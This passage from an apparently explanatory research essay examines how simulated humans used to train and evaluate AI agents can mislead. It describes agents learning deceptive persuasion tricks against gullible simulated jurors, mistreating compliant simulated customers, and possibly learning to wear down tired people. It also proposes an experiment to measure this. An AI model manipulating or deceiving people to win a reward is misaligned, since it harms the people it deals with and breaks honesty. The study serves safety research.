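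The researchers' alternative, which scored 81, keeps an explicit estimate of the listener's current belief and updates it after each message using a Bayesian network (a model of how probabilities depend on one another). *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also applies cognitive models to simulated persuasion. A simulated listener whose beliefs change more realistically should better predict how far an argument will move someone. It could still reward false arguments, because these can persuade people too.

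Wei and colleagues' simulated juror was a language model given instructions, the kind of listener that scored 64. The prosecutors' near-total success with it is therefore weak evidence of how many real jurors they would convince.

### Gullible and compliant counterparts

Tricks work better on a gullible simulated person than on real people. The simulated juror accepted surveillance footage from a case that predates the First World War, evidence that a real juror would probably dismiss as absurd. The success rate in simulation therefore exaggerates the danger. But nothing in training discouraged the trick, so the agent will also try it on people, and a less absurd version may fool some of them.

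A compliant counterpart has the opposite effect, because it hides the harm done by bad treatment. The phone company's simulated customer restarted its phone as often as the agent asked. On τ-bench, people complained where simulators politely tried something else, and GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than people did. A company that searched simulated conversations for complaints or low ratings would find too few. Some kinds of harm can't appear at all, since a simulated buyer who overpays isn't left with less money to live on.

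Simulators may also miss tactics that work only on people. Someone who is tired or embarrassed may accept a poor offer to end the conversation, while a language model can refuse a twentieth time as easily as the first. An agent trained against such a model isn't rewarded for wearing people down, though it may do so by accident. If designers make the simulated person tire as people do, the agent can learn to exploit that. Designers who use more realistic simulators therefore still need to penalize harmful conduct, perhaps even more than before.

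The human comparisons on τ-bench mostly found that simulators overstate an agent's success, but they tested honest requests for refunds and flights, not manipulation. Suh and colleagues' writing study and the chess study didn't measure manipulation either. The closest evidence comes from El and Zou's test of sales pitches on real people, but few of those pitches were misleading.

Researchers could measure this more directly without having a deceptive agent talk to people. They could take a trained agent's messages, remove the false claim from a random half, and show them to both volunteers and simulators. If the claim influenced the simulators much more than the volunteers, the simulators would be too gullible. If it influenced the volunteers more, tests in simulation would understate the danger. The researchers would need to tell the volunteers the truth afterwards.
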